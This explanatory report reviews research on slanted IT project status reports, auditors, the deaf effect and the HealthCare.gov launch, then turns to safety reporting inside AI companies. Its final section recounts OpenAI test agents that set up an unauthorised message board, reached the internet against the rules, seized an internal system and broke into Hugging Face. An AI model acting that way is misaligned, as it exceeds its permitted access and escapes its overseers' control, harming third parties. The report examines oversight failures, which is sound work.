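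Asking recipients to rate reports is a useful check on senders who overrate their own. But recipients aren't in a good position to judge honesty, because an executive who hasn't yet discovered that the reports are watermelons would presumably rate them highly.

### Workplaces where people look out for themselves

The wider organisation also affects how people report. Smith, Thompson and Iacovou (2006), in *The Impact of Organizational Ethical Climate on Reporting Behaviors in Information Systems*, surveyed people who reported to project managers, one level further down. They sent 500 questionnaires to people working on IT projects for an eastern US state and received 228 usable replies. A journal version followed in 2009.

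Respondents rated statements about how people in their organisation behaved and said how often they themselves misreported in ways such as changing progress reports to fit the project manager's expectations or leaving out facts. Misreporting was more frequent among those who thought people in their organisation mainly looked after their own interests (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) and less frequent among those who thought people strictly followed rules and professional codes (−0.15).

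Team spirit had no reliable link with misreporting when the analysis held self-interest constant, which surprised the researchers. Team spirit may still help, however. Respondents who saw a lot of it mostly saw little self-interest (a correlation of −0.62), and they also misreported slightly less (−0.14). Because the two were so closely related, some of the difference attributed to self-interest may have been due to team spirit as well.

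Together, these perceptions of the workplace explained only 10% of the variation in misreporting. Differences between individuals may explain some of the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that state employees who were more inclined to take risks, or had higher career ambitions, were more likely to misreport. The finding on ambition is consistent with the finding on executives' power, since a superior's influence over promotions matters most to employees who want to be promoted.

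The state auditor and an executive from the respondent's own organisation signed the survey's covering letter. Smith and colleagues think this official backing helped them get so many replies. But it may also have discouraged people from admitting that they withheld information, even though the questionnaire promised strict anonymity. Employees in the most punitive workplaces had the most reason to be careful, so the survey may understate how much the workplace affects whether people withhold information.

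### Why these surveys can't show what causes what

Respondents answered each survey only once, about the project, their superiors and their own reporting, so the surveys can show that distrust and slanted reports go together but not which came first. A manager might slant his reports because he distrusts the executive, or he might stop trusting her because she caught him slanting a report and then treated him coldly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a workplace and the way its people report could each influence the other.

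A person's mood or loyalties can also affect all his answers. Someone angry with his employer may describe the executive as untrustworthy, the reports as poor and the project as a failure, even if he would have called all three acceptable a month earlier.

The link between good reports and good projects could also arise because trouble causes both slanted reports and bad results. As an invented example, suppose that 100 projects are healthy and 100 are troubled. Managers slant their reports on 20% of the healthy projects and 60% of the troubled ones. Healthy projects succeed 80% of the time and troubled ones 30% of the time, regardless of what managers report.

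| | Candid reports | Slanted reports |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy projects | 64 of 80 succeed | 16 of 20 succeed |
| Troubled projects | 12 of 40 succeed | 18 of 60 succeed |
| All projects | 76 of 120 succeed (63%) | 34 of 80 succeed (43%) |

In this example, projects with candid reports do much better overall, even though candour has no effect on any project. A survey would still find a link between candour and success. Researchers could learn more by measuring trust and each project's condition at the start, then comparing later reports with what happened. They would still need to compare projects that started in similar condition.

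Honest reports probably still help, because an executive can't fix a problem she doesn't know about, but the surveys don't show how much.

### The trouble with a powerful sponsor

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the usual advice for more than two decades has been to give every major project a senior executive as sponsor. The sponsor can find money and staff and keep the project on the organisation's agenda. But the surveys suggest people report less accurately to a sponsor they see as powerful. In another study, project managers said they would be less willing to report truthfully on a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed.

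Weak sponsors wouldn't necessarily be better. Organisations presumably give their most powerful sponsors to their most important projects, and *Biased project status reports*, the survey of 91 government professionals, linked importance itself to more bias. A manager on such a project might hide just as much from a junior sponsor. The surveys also don't compare the harm from less accurate reports with the benefit of a sponsor who can get the project more staff.

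A sponsor has power over the rest of the organisation, which helps her get resources, and over the project manager's career, which seems to make him cautious. An organisation could try to reduce only her power over his career, for example by having somebody else write his performance review. That would help only if he believed her opinion of him no longer counted for much, which may be hard to achieve if she is a vice president.

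The magazine article also suggests that project managers could report to a project management office as well as to the sponsor, and that the head of that office could mentor them. Organisations could also pair powerful sponsors with powerful project managers, who have less to fear from such sponsors. These ideas follow from the survey findings, but the article gives no results from trying them. A project management office could make things worse if it wrote its own summary for the sponsor, because that would add another level where green shifting could happen.

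### Auditors who warned their employers

Executives don't always act on the bad news they receive. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, credits the term "deaf effect" for this to Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who interviewed IT auditors for a study published in 2001. Some of the auditors worked for the organisation whose projects they checked, and others came from outside. Monitoring projects was part of their job, so they had a clearer duty to speak up than a typical team member.

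Many of them reported that they or somebody else had spoken up, sometimes with good results. One internal auditor warned that a new system could bring down his company's core operations, and the company stopped the project. He had considered resigning, but support from his audit group and senior executives kept him going. In another case, external auditors told two of the client's top executives that they would withdraw unless the project changed, and it did. External auditors could take such risks more easily because they depended less on the organisation for their living.

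Other auditors knew that a project was in serious trouble and said nothing. One thought it would probably be "career suicide" to tell an executive vice president to abandon a project he had championed for years. Another had lost a job after raising the alarm. He now had a house and a family and wouldn't go over his manager's head without that manager's support.

Executives sometimes ignored auditors who spoke up. One team wrote to more senior executives after the vice president in charge of IT refused to listen. Another auditor wrote many reports and raised his concerns as high as he could. His superiors then took him to lunch, thanked him and told him they "really won't be needing you anymore".

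False reports can contribute to the deaf effect. One auditor, whose warning executives had played down, thought they didn't believe him partly because the head of IT, an operations manager and the project manager were giving them more reassuring accounts of the project. So besides leaving an executive uninformed, a green report can give her a reason to reject someone else's warning.

Keil and Robey described four types of organisation, according to whether people pass on bad news and whether managers listen to it:

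| | Managers listen | Managers don't listen |
|---|---|---|
| People speak up | Healthy | Ostrich |
| People stay silent | Cover-up | Deaf-dumb-blind |

In a cover-up organisation, managers want to know about problems, but people conceal them to protect themselves and their colleagues. In an ostrich organisation, people raise problems that managers prefer not to hear about.

The types probably aren't very stable. People who see managers ignore or dismiss their colleagues have good reason to stop speaking, so an ostrich organisation may gradually become deaf-dumb-blind. A single company can also contain several types. Auditors told Keil and Robey that some units welcomed their findings while others in the same organisation didn't want to hear them.

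These stories come only from the auditors. The executives might have said that a warning was vague, or that they had considered it and decided the project was still worth the risk. Auditors are also more likely to remember the warnings that turned out to be right and to tell researchers about them.

Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, studied 11 more cases and distinguished managers who didn't hear a warning from those who ignored it and those who overruled it. They again relied on internal auditors, who chose cases they could easily recall. The relationship between auditor and manager survived the disagreement in some cases and grew more distant in others.

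Overruling a warning is different from not hearing it. An executive who considers the evidence and decides to continue may be making a mistake, but she is doing her job. An auditor may be unable to tell which happened, because the project continues either way.

### Whose warnings executives believe

In experiments on when people dismiss a warning, researchers give every participant the same bad news and vary who it comes from.

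Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, gave 60 students an auditor's negative report on a project. Some read that the auditor was credible, while others read that the auditor lacked expertise or tended to raise false alarms. Students who considered the auditor more credible found the report more relevant, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to change course.

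The paper also reports that the auditor's gender affected how relevant the report seemed. Sarens and Nuijten, summarising the same experiment, instead attribute an effect to the decision maker's gender. The experiment had only 60 students, so either effect would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

Discounting a warning from someone who often raises false alarms is partly sensible. Suppose that 20 of an executive's 100 projects are failing. One auditor warns her about 18 of them and, wrongly, about 8 of the 80 healthy ones, so 69% of his warnings are right (18 out of 26). Another auditor warns her about the same 18 and, wrongly, about 48 healthy ones, so only 27% of his warnings are right (18 out of 66). She learns little from each of the second auditor's warnings, since she already knew that 20% of her projects were failing. But if she ignores them all, she will miss the same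 18 failing projects that the first auditor found. It would be better to make a quick check each time he warns her.

In a second experiment in Cuellar's 2007 paper, 105 undergraduates each played the leader of a project. They received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it back for more testing. The researchers varied the messenger's credibility and whether reporting on projects was part of his official role. Both affected how relevant the students found the warning. Students who saw less risk in the situation, or were more willing to take risks, were less likely to change course.

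Executives may take a warning less seriously when it comes from someone whose job doesn't include giving warnings. This is a problem for organisations that rely on technical staff to notice trouble, because a tester or programmer often learns of a fault before an auditor does. A project could reduce this problem by formally asking certain testers to report on whether a system is ready.

Later work studied the executive as well as the messenger. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, found that men were more willing than women to take risks and less likely to perceive them, which made men more likely to ignore the warning. In his 2009 dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar added two causes, a highly political environment and an illusion of control, in which decision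 makers overestimate their influence over the outcome. The political environment may matter because an executive who expects colleagues to use bad news against each other can easily dismiss a true warning as an attack.

In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) report two experiments on how the messenger's relationship with the decision maker affects the response to a warning. When participants saw the messenger as a partner, they thought the warning was more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project.

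A partner had less influence when the choice was framed in terms of losses, and more when decision makers felt they had a lot of control over the project. The result about control seems to conflict with Cuellar's finding that an illusion of control makes people deaf to warnings. Both could be true if confident executives dismiss warnings from opponents but are willing to act on advice from someone they consider to be on their side.

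Auditors' warnings are valuable partly because they are independent of the project. An auditor who wants to be seen as a partner may start to soften his findings to stay on good terms with the project manager. But acting like a police officer has risks too, since Keil and colleagues found that auditors' scrutiny can lead project teams to report defensively.

### Why a warning may not be enough to stop a project

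An executive may believe a warning and still continue the project. When an organisation keeps putting resources into a project despite signs that it is failing, researchers call this escalation. Sarens and Nuijten describe two habits of thought that contribute to it.

The sunk cost effect is people's tendency to continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. Suppose a company has spent £8 million on a system that will cost another £5 million to finish and will then be worth £3 million. The company should stop, because it would be paying £5 million for something worth £3 million, and the £8 million is gone either way. But an executive who thinks of stopping as losing £8 million may prefer to gamble on the project recovering, since people often take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. This may be why a partner's warning had less influence in the experiments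 when the choice was about losses.

The completion effect, sometimes called the 90 per cent syndrome, is the tendency to continue a project because the end seems near. According to Sarens and Nuijten, a comparison of managers and students found that senior managers were strongly inclined to disregard unfavourable information when a project was nearly complete.

Watermelon reporting makes the completion effect worse. A project that has been reported as "90% complete" for six months will look almost finished to an executive, so an auditor who recommends stopping it will seem unreasonable. The same executive might have decided differently if the project had been accurately reported as 50% complete.

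### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government website where people in states without their own online marketplace can buy private health insurance. It opened on 1 October 2013, and users immediately ran into outages and faults. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ran the project, and the contractor CGI Federal built the main system.

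An MIT Sloan Management Review article opens with the project as an example, and the dates it gives make the failure look like a cover-up. An outside consulting firm gave a clear warning in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials heard about its report in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the work was on track. They accused the contractors and the administration of withholding information.

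For the official inquiry by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), investigators interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and reviewed thousands of documents. Their account of the nine months before the launch confirms that HHS hired the consultants McKinsey in early 2013 to review the project, but it doesn't cover the White House briefings or the assurances to Congress. Those two details come from the press reports that the magazine cites.

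The consultants' warning was one of many. CMS received 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, all detailed and formally submitted to senior leaders or project managers. A technical adviser wrote six reports for the head of CMS and other leaders in 2012. Another firm, TurningPoint, produced 11 technical reports, including one in April 2013 that listed poor planning for the website's capacity among the ten biggest risks. Just before the launch, testers found the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned.

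Few people saw all of this. TurningPoint's reports went only to technical staff, and McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials. The chief technician on the project said that he and his colleagues didn't know about McKinsey's findings. Senior officials therefore had advice on how to manage the project but lacked the technical evidence of how badly it was going.

CMS staff also became less willing to pass on bad news as the problems grew worse. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, their correspondence suggests that they mostly believed they would succeed in the end and saw little benefit in causing alarm. They were also too busy trying to finish the work to answer executives' questions. Fear, which the experiments on the mum effect might lead one to expect, may have played a larger part than the correspondence suggests, since people don't necessarily admit to it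 in work emails. Still, an executive's promise not to punish anybody would not have changed the minds of staff who stayed silent out of optimism.

Communication with the contractor had a similar weakness, because its warnings did not reach anyone who would act on them. From February 2012, CGI Federal repeatedly told CMS in its weekly status reports that late decisions about what the website should do were delaying the work, but the decisions kept changing. CGI Federal's managers later said they should have warned the head of CMS directly but had not, mainly because they were following the normal chain of command.

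The inquiry gives several reasons why CMS's leaders didn't grasp how bad things were. Non-technical officials found it hard to judge how serious the technical problems were. Nobody combined the separate problems into one account of the whole project. Negative reports had also become so common that they no longer alarmed anyone.

Leaders responded weakly to some of the warnings. After critics said the project needed a single leader, CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer, who already had a demanding job. It didn't formally announce the appointment or define the new responsibilities, although staff said later that "the group sort of knew". This response is hard to classify as not hearing, ignoring or overruling. A weak response may be more dangerous than none, because everyone can believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

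The project also had a powerful sponsor in the President. The chief operating officer called it his number one priority, and the White House had publicly committed to the October date. CGI Federal said it believed CMS would therefore not delay, so it never asked for more time. Some officials feared that a late launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the health insurance law. Others wrongly thought the law required the website to be ready on 1 October, when it required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014. The inquiry found no sign that CMS's leaders had seriously discussed a delay.

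Past experience gave them another reason for confidence. CMS had launched a website for Medicare's prescription drug benefit three weeks late, after several postponements, and had fixed problems with the programme after it began. One official said of HealthCare.gov that "it is always like this on major projects". People who have rescued several troubled projects can easily assume they will rescue the next one, even when it is hopeless.

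Leaders did try to see the system for themselves. A month before people could enrol, CMS asked for a live demonstration, but CGI Federal showed pictures of the software instead. The company later gave two successful live demonstrations, but these didn't show whether the software could handle the number of people who would use it in October.

All this makes the September assurances to Congress harder to judge. The inquiry's interviews indicate that senior CMS leaders thought the technical work was on schedule, or close enough that a determined effort would finish it in time. On 29 September the head of CMS emailed the government's chief technology officer that the website would be ready. Testers had just found that the website could handle substantially more people after a rush to double its computing capacity. An official who told Congress the project was on track may therefore have believed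 it. The contractors were closer to the faults and would have had less excuse, but the inquiry doesn't establish what each witness knew.

If people had spoken openly earlier, it might have made more difference here than on CONFIRM. Two months before the launch, only 51 CMS staff were working on the project, and the agency then added 60 from elsewhere. Some people thought it was already too late for newcomers to learn the work. The inquiry suggests that CMS and its contractors might have added staff sooner if people had been more open about the project's condition. Once the launch had exposed the faults to everyone, CMS and its contractors, with help from outside experts, got the website working for large numbers of users within two months.

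## Does closer scrutiny make reports more honest?

Closer scrutiny makes some reports more honest, but it can also teach people to reveal less. The most detailed evidence is Keil and colleagues' 2014 study of nine IT projects in one US state. Auditors checked every project's reports each month, and all but one of the teams still misreported something. The study shows that audits don't reliably prevent misreporting and can provoke it, but it doesn't show how often they provoke it.

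### A board that could stop the money

The auditors whom Keil and Robey interviewed could often do little more than warn their superiors. The state's IT oversight board had much more power. It was independent of the agencies running the projects, and the state could not pay out money for a large project without the board's certification. Quality assurance staff read the monthly reports and advised the board, which questioned agencies at public meetings. Keil and colleagues call both groups "auditors".

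The researchers chose nine of the 37 projects the board oversaw, leaving out any still in planning. The nine belonged to six agencies and ranged in cost from $3 million to over $100 million. Over ten months they held 118 interviews with 95 people, including managers, technical staff, users, contractors and the auditors themselves. When the researchers selected the projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow.

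The study found misreporting on eight of the nine projects, but misreporting didn't always mean that a project was failing. Project F's reports, for example, misdescribed some of its spending, but the project finished its $3 million system. Project B was more worrying. Its managers reported delays without explaining them, and the agency paid out half of the supplier's budget when the supplier had delivered only 10% of the functions. Midway through the study, the board still rated Project B green.

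### How distrust grew on Project A

Project A was a statewide system for police, fire and rescue services. After five years and over $25 million, only three of the state's several dozen counties were using it, as a pilot. The agency had bought a product designed for a single city or county, and local services wouldn't agree to work in the same way. The project had already re-baselined several times.

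The distrust started with a different system, which a previous chief information officer at the agency built without asking for certification because she expected the board to object. The board found out just before the rollout and questioned her successor in public. Afterwards, according to one Project A manager, the board demanded more from this agency than from others, even when the agency's projects were less risky.

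Project A's staff thought the scrutiny was unfair and didn't help the project. They believed board members didn't read what they sent. One manager complained that the auditors had emailed a list of concerns, all of which the team had already addressed in its documents. Another said the board's "public humiliation" of agencies made staff want to hide things.

Some staff therefore answered only the question they were asked. The day before one interview, the auditors had asked a project manager whether he had a schedule showing which counties would go next. He said no, though the team had known for a month which counties were next and lacked only the dates. The state's chief technology officer phoned the agency, and the agency's head was soon complaining that the team didn't even have a schedule.

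Behaviour like this looked to the auditors like incompetence or deceit. One board member remembered the agency repeatedly promising that an analysis, a contract or a fix would be ready in one more month. When the auditors asked for an implementation plan, they received the same document the team had submitted almost a year earlier. They also believed the agency had installed the system in more local offices after they told it to stop.

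They responded with more questions, and the board eventually withdrew the project's certification. The board then certified only a planning process, which missed its deadlines.

Keil and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle:

1. Auditors scrutinise a project's reports.
2. Staff decide that the scrutiny is unfair or has no value.
3. They put less effort into the reports and reveal less.
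4. Auditors notice the gaps and conclude that the staff are incompetent or dishonest.
5. They scrutinise the next report more closely.

Staff and auditors both behave sensibly given what they can see, but neither group expects its own behavior to affect the other's. Evasive answers bring more questions, which bring more evasion. When the researchers asked a board member which incident had destroyed his confidence in Project A, he couldn't name one, because his confidence had declined over several years.

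The idea of a cycle may understate the project side's responsibility. The agency had defied the board before the board became suspicious, and if the auditors were right about the unauthorised installations, they had good reason to keep checking. People who have withheld information also have a motive to blame how the auditors behaved.

Some of the pressure to misreport may have come from inside the agency. One of Project A's managers, whom the auditors considered honest, reportedly told them that "higher-ups" had ordered the team to resubmit the old plan. He lost his reporting duties shortly afterwards. Keil and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, but if his superiors did punish him for candour, politer auditors would not have stopped the misreporting.

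### Five ways to keep auditors from noticing

The interviewees described five tactics for escaping the auditors' attention. The first, selective highlighting, means reporting a problem where nobody is likely to notice it. On Project I, the team could not finish its planned training by the deadline. A supervisor said that anyone who worked through the figures in the monthly reports could see this, but he had not marked it as a risk. If the project ran late, he could point out that he had reported it.

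Reclassifying means moving a cost or a task to a heading that attracts fewer questions. Project F's budget mistakenly left out a database the project needed. The agency reported a $500,000 operating expense for the data, then used some of the money for hardware, system improvements and training. An executive said the agency hadn't told the board because the board would have wanted to know whether the project's scope was changing.

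After the board asked about delays on Project C, managers redefined the promised deliverables by cutting functions from each release so that it would be ready on time. The numbered releases kept arriving on schedule, and the status reports didn't mention the missing functions. Staff believed that the auditors checked only whether something had arrived on each date.

Others chose the numbers that looked best. One project reported its contractors' cost at the budgeted rate of $60 an hour, regardless of what it paid them. If it had paid $75, the report would have shown $600,000 for 10,000 hours of work that cost $750,000. Another interviewee described projects that kept one set of books for themselves and a padded set for the auditors.

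The fifth tactic is to keep work from counting as a "project", the category to which the board's rules applied. One test was whether the budget exceeded $500,000, and interviewees said that some agencies split their work into pieces below that limit. The evidence for this tactic is weaker than for the others, because the people quoted were talking about agencies other than their own. One of them inferred it from never seeing a certain large agency at the board's meetings.

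With most of these tactics, each statement is defensible. Project I's figures were correct, Project C did deliver a release on each due date, and a $400,000 piece of work is below the limit. The other two tactics can involve false statements. A budgeted rate is false if the report presents it as actual spending, and Project F's money was not only for data. Project D, which also reclassified work, went further. It reported itself complete with about $150,000 of work still to do, and moved that work into later phases too small for the board to oversee.

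An auditor who checked the reports from Projects I and C line by line would therefore have found nothing untrue. To find the problems, she would have had to add up the training hours herself, or compare each release's features with those in the original plan.

### What the auditors noticed

The auditors were suspicious when a task planned for the following month was missing from that month's report, or when all the intermediate dates moved but the final date didn't. They also believed late reports were less accurate, because a team in trouble would want to leave the auditors little time to find errors. They asked the researchers not to show the agencies their list of over 100 such checks, in case staff wrote reports to pass them.

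At the researchers' request, two of the quality assurance staff rated their confidence in the reports from 33 projects over two months. Their most common rating was 70%, and they never gave more than 90%. They didn't like to call the inaccuracies lies. One said people naturally hope to fix a problem before the next report, so they leave it out of the current one.

The ratings support one step in the cycle, from distrust to more scrutiny. The two auditors said they put high effort into following up 12 of the 20 reports in which they had 50% or 60% confidence, but only 1 of the 19 in which they had 80% or 90%. They put only medium effort into the four reports they trusted least, perhaps because they no longer expected useful answers. The auditors estimated both their confidence and their effort, so they may have made their answers consistent.

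Concentrating on the least trusted projects is a reasonable use of limited time, but it gives teams a reason to look trustworthy. Project F's team named an experienced and well-trusted manager as the official project manager, although he had no involvement and one of the system's users ran the project. The quality assurance staff told the researchers that the team hadn't tried to hide anything from quality assurance.

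### The project that didn't misreport

Project E was replacing the main administrative software of a large state agency. The auditors apparently didn't know its managers' reputations, so they insisted on attending the monthly steering meetings and reviewing the requirements for suppliers. This angered the managers. But the two sides spent time together and agreed on what the reports should contain, and the researchers found no misreporting.

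Keil and colleagues conclude that a clear understanding of what auditors expect is one way to prevent the cycle. That is plausible, since a team that doesn't know what counts as a full report can easily seem evasive. But the conclusion comes from one project, Project E, on which the researchers interviewed eight people. Its managers may have been more honest than those on the other projects, or better at hiding things from researchers.

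The paper also contradicts itself about this project. In describing its methods, it says that the whole cycle appeared in five projects and parts of it in the other four, which would include Project E. In presenting its findings, it says that no part of the cycle appeared in Project E. The managers' anger might explain the discrepancy. Resentment of scrutiny is a step in the cycle, and the researchers may have counted it in one place but not the other. The findings are probably more reliable, since they discuss Project E by name.

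Project E's reports were honest, but the board still rated it green. Its original budget was $26 million, and by the end of the study its expected cost was $100 million. Midway through the study, the board rated both the budget and the project as a whole green. The overrun may have become clear only later, or the board may have been judging the project against a revised budget. If neither is true, the board gave those ratings despite having an honest account of a project heading for almost four times its original budget.

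### Do audits usually backfire?

The other projects don't all fit the cycle. On Project B, the auditors threatened to commission an external audit and make the agency pay for it. In response, the managers improved their reporting, so the auditors eventually relaxed their scrutiny. On Project G, a warning letter to the agency's senior management led to a new project manager. Project D's managers misreported while the auditors were paying them little attention, so closer scrutiny of that project can't have caused the misreporting, although fear of it may have.

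Scrutiny failed in another way in Project H. The auditors sent warning letters and threatened to withdraw certification, but the agency executive who received the letters never told the project team about them. The warnings could therefore hardly have made the team more honest or more evasive.

The study also has no comparison group. The board audited all nine projects, so we don't know how their teams would have reported without audits. Even if the audits had halved misreporting, the researchers could have heard the same complaints. They didn't count misreports before and after the auditors increased their scrutiny, so the claim that scrutiny caused more evasion rests mainly on what people said about their own motives, often years after the events.

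The setting may have made matters worse than they would be in most companies. As many as 50 people could be in the room while the board questioned a manager, and some interviewees said the board made personal criticisms. The agencies were also used to a lot of independence. But many staff resented the quality assurance team's private questions almost as much as the public ones, so questioning managers in private might not have helped much. Keil and colleagues suggest repeating the study in private companies and with confidential audits.

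*Biased project status reports*, by contrast, links weak controls to slanted reports. This is only a correlation, and a control can be much milder than an oversight board that can stop a project's funding. But it is a reason to doubt that organisations would get more honest reports by checking less. Keil and colleagues also warn against concluding that less auditing would be better.

### How well supported are the remedies?

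The same researchers have proposed several remedies, in their paper and in MIT Sloan Management Review, but none seems to have been tested on real status reports.

| Remedy | Evidence that it makes reports more honest |
|---|---|
| Build trust between staff and those who check or receive reports | Correlations in surveys, and managers' answers about imaginary projects |
| Agree in advance what reports should contain | One project |
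| Ask people at several levels | Proposed only |
| Send reports to a project management office as well | Proposed only |
| Have executives be candid with staff | Correlation in a survey |
| Reward accurate reporting | Experiments with imaginary projects |
| Show each side the other's techniques | Proposed only |

Trust has the most evidence behind it, but nearly all of it concerns managers' trust in their own bosses. *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions*, for example, asked managers about a supervisor. An outside auditor has a different job and may need to keep some distance. The researchers suggest that auditors and project managers meet every quarter to discuss successes and lessons learned, but nobody has shown that such meetings build trust or make reports more honest.

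Before each board meeting, one chief information officer in the state phoned the member who asked most of the questions and found out what they would be, which he said left him "75% prepared". This may have improved his relationship with the board, but it may also have made the questions less useful, since a manager who knows them in advance has time to prepare reassuring answers.

*Partners or opponents* (Nuijten, Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked at the relationship between auditors and managers from the auditors' side, using cases in which managers had ignored a warning. It linked some of the auditors' responses to the role of inspector and others to that of consultant, and traced how each affected the relationship over time. This may help auditors decide how to respond when a manager dismisses their findings. Whether project teams tell consultants more than they tell inspectors is a separate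 question.

The researchers are also inconsistent about whether trust can be repaired. In the magazine, they write that friendly meetings will no longer work once the cycle is firmly established, and that a reporting system can reach a point of no return. In the paper, they expect that the cycle would reverse if both sides were committed to breaking it and revealed their techniques to each other, though they acknowledge that somebody would have to try this to find out. The auditors expected the opposite, so they kept their checklist secret.

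Asking people at several levels makes sense if they answer independently. Suppose each of three people would conceal a failing project from an executive 40% of the time. If they decide separately, all three will conceal it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they have agreed on a story, or their manager has told them what to say, all three will still conceal it 40% of the time, and the executive will feel much surer of a false answer. Project H offers a little support for asking around, because one observer said the only way to learn what was going on was to talk to people in the hall.

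The proposal for a project management office is harder to assess, because the nine projects already had a second recipient for their reports, the board, and managers were hiding things from it. The mentoring office the researchers have in mind would presumably have to stay out of funding decisions, or managers would have the same reasons to be careful with it as with the board.

The evidence for candour from executives is the survey of 561 project managers, which found a link between executives' communication and honest reporting. The survey couldn't show which came first, but candour takes little effort and is worth having for other reasons.

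Rewards have come closest to being tested, in experiments by Tan and colleagues in the United States and Singapore. But those experiments compared reward with punishment by imaginary employers, so they can't show how much a reward adds where nobody is punished. A real employer would also have to know which reports were accurate, often months before the project's outcome made this clear. Rewarding people simply for reporting trouble would encourage them to exaggerate.

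The paper also suggests rotating staff between projects and auditing, so that each side learns how the other works. The magazine article warns that rotation could make auditors less objective. An auditor who expects to return to project work has some reason to go easy on future colleagues.

### The nearest field trial

No field trial of any of these remedies on IT status reports had come to light by 2026. The nearest is an experiment at a US telemarketing company, reported by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. It varied how closely the company monitored its callers while they kept working under their usual managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the experiment involved 768 employees who phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit organisation.

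When monitoring fell, a significant fraction of the callers cheated more, as they would if only the risk of getting caught had restrained them. But Nagin and colleagues found that a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the study.

The experiment partly supports both sides of the argument about audits. Monitoring restrained some people, so an organisation that abandoned it would probably get more cheating. The link with fairness also fits what Project A's staff said about the board. However, a sales call is much easier to check than a project manager's judgement that a system will be ready by June, and an auditor who can't check a claim may deter nobody. The company also didn't treat callers fairly or unfairly at random, so those already inclined to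 cheat may have thought badly of their employer because it gave them an excuse.

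## How has bad news about safety travelled inside AI companies?

Bad news about safety has reached the executives of AI companies unevenly. At OpenAI, staff saw AI models breaking their limits about six weeks before the models broke into another company's systems, but the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July had only partial information. In September, OpenAI held back its newest model because its researchers had raised concerns. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed employees, so it covers only what they chose to disclose.

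### Who assesses, who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement report to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed these risks, but OpenAI denies doing so.

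Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework. By November a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group "may" look at these decisions, so some decisions may never reach the group.

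Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on written Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outsiders to review them. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been entitled to regular briefings and can request an outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve a report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own model adds little risk.

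Staff can also bypass these routes. Anthropic has an emergency alert system, a forum for suggestions and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to give employees who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the law.

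No AI company seems to publish RAG ratings of its safety work. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, but these describe how much harm a model could do, not whether its safeguards are working. A Critical model with strong safeguards may be safer than a High model with weak ones. Outsiders therefore can't check for watermelons by comparing published ratings with their own, as GAO did with the federal IT Dashboard.

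### What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. The test measured how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

OpenAI described the events on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer document, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Together they give this sequence:

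| Date | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Unclear |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
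| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to the break-in | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took another three days to find that its own agents were responsible.

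The leaders in charge of the response on 5 and 6 July didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. But a team had seen an agent using it in May, and the responders to the June alert had traced suspicious activity to it. OpenAI has not made clear whether the May team told anybody. The team may have kept quiet or told someone who thought the matter was minor.

The decision on 27 June looks more like an honest mistake. The agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking presumably seemed normal. The technical report says that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Security staff could close the gap the agents had used without asking why agents that were supposed to work separately were writing to each other. This is roughly what happened in July, when staff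 fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

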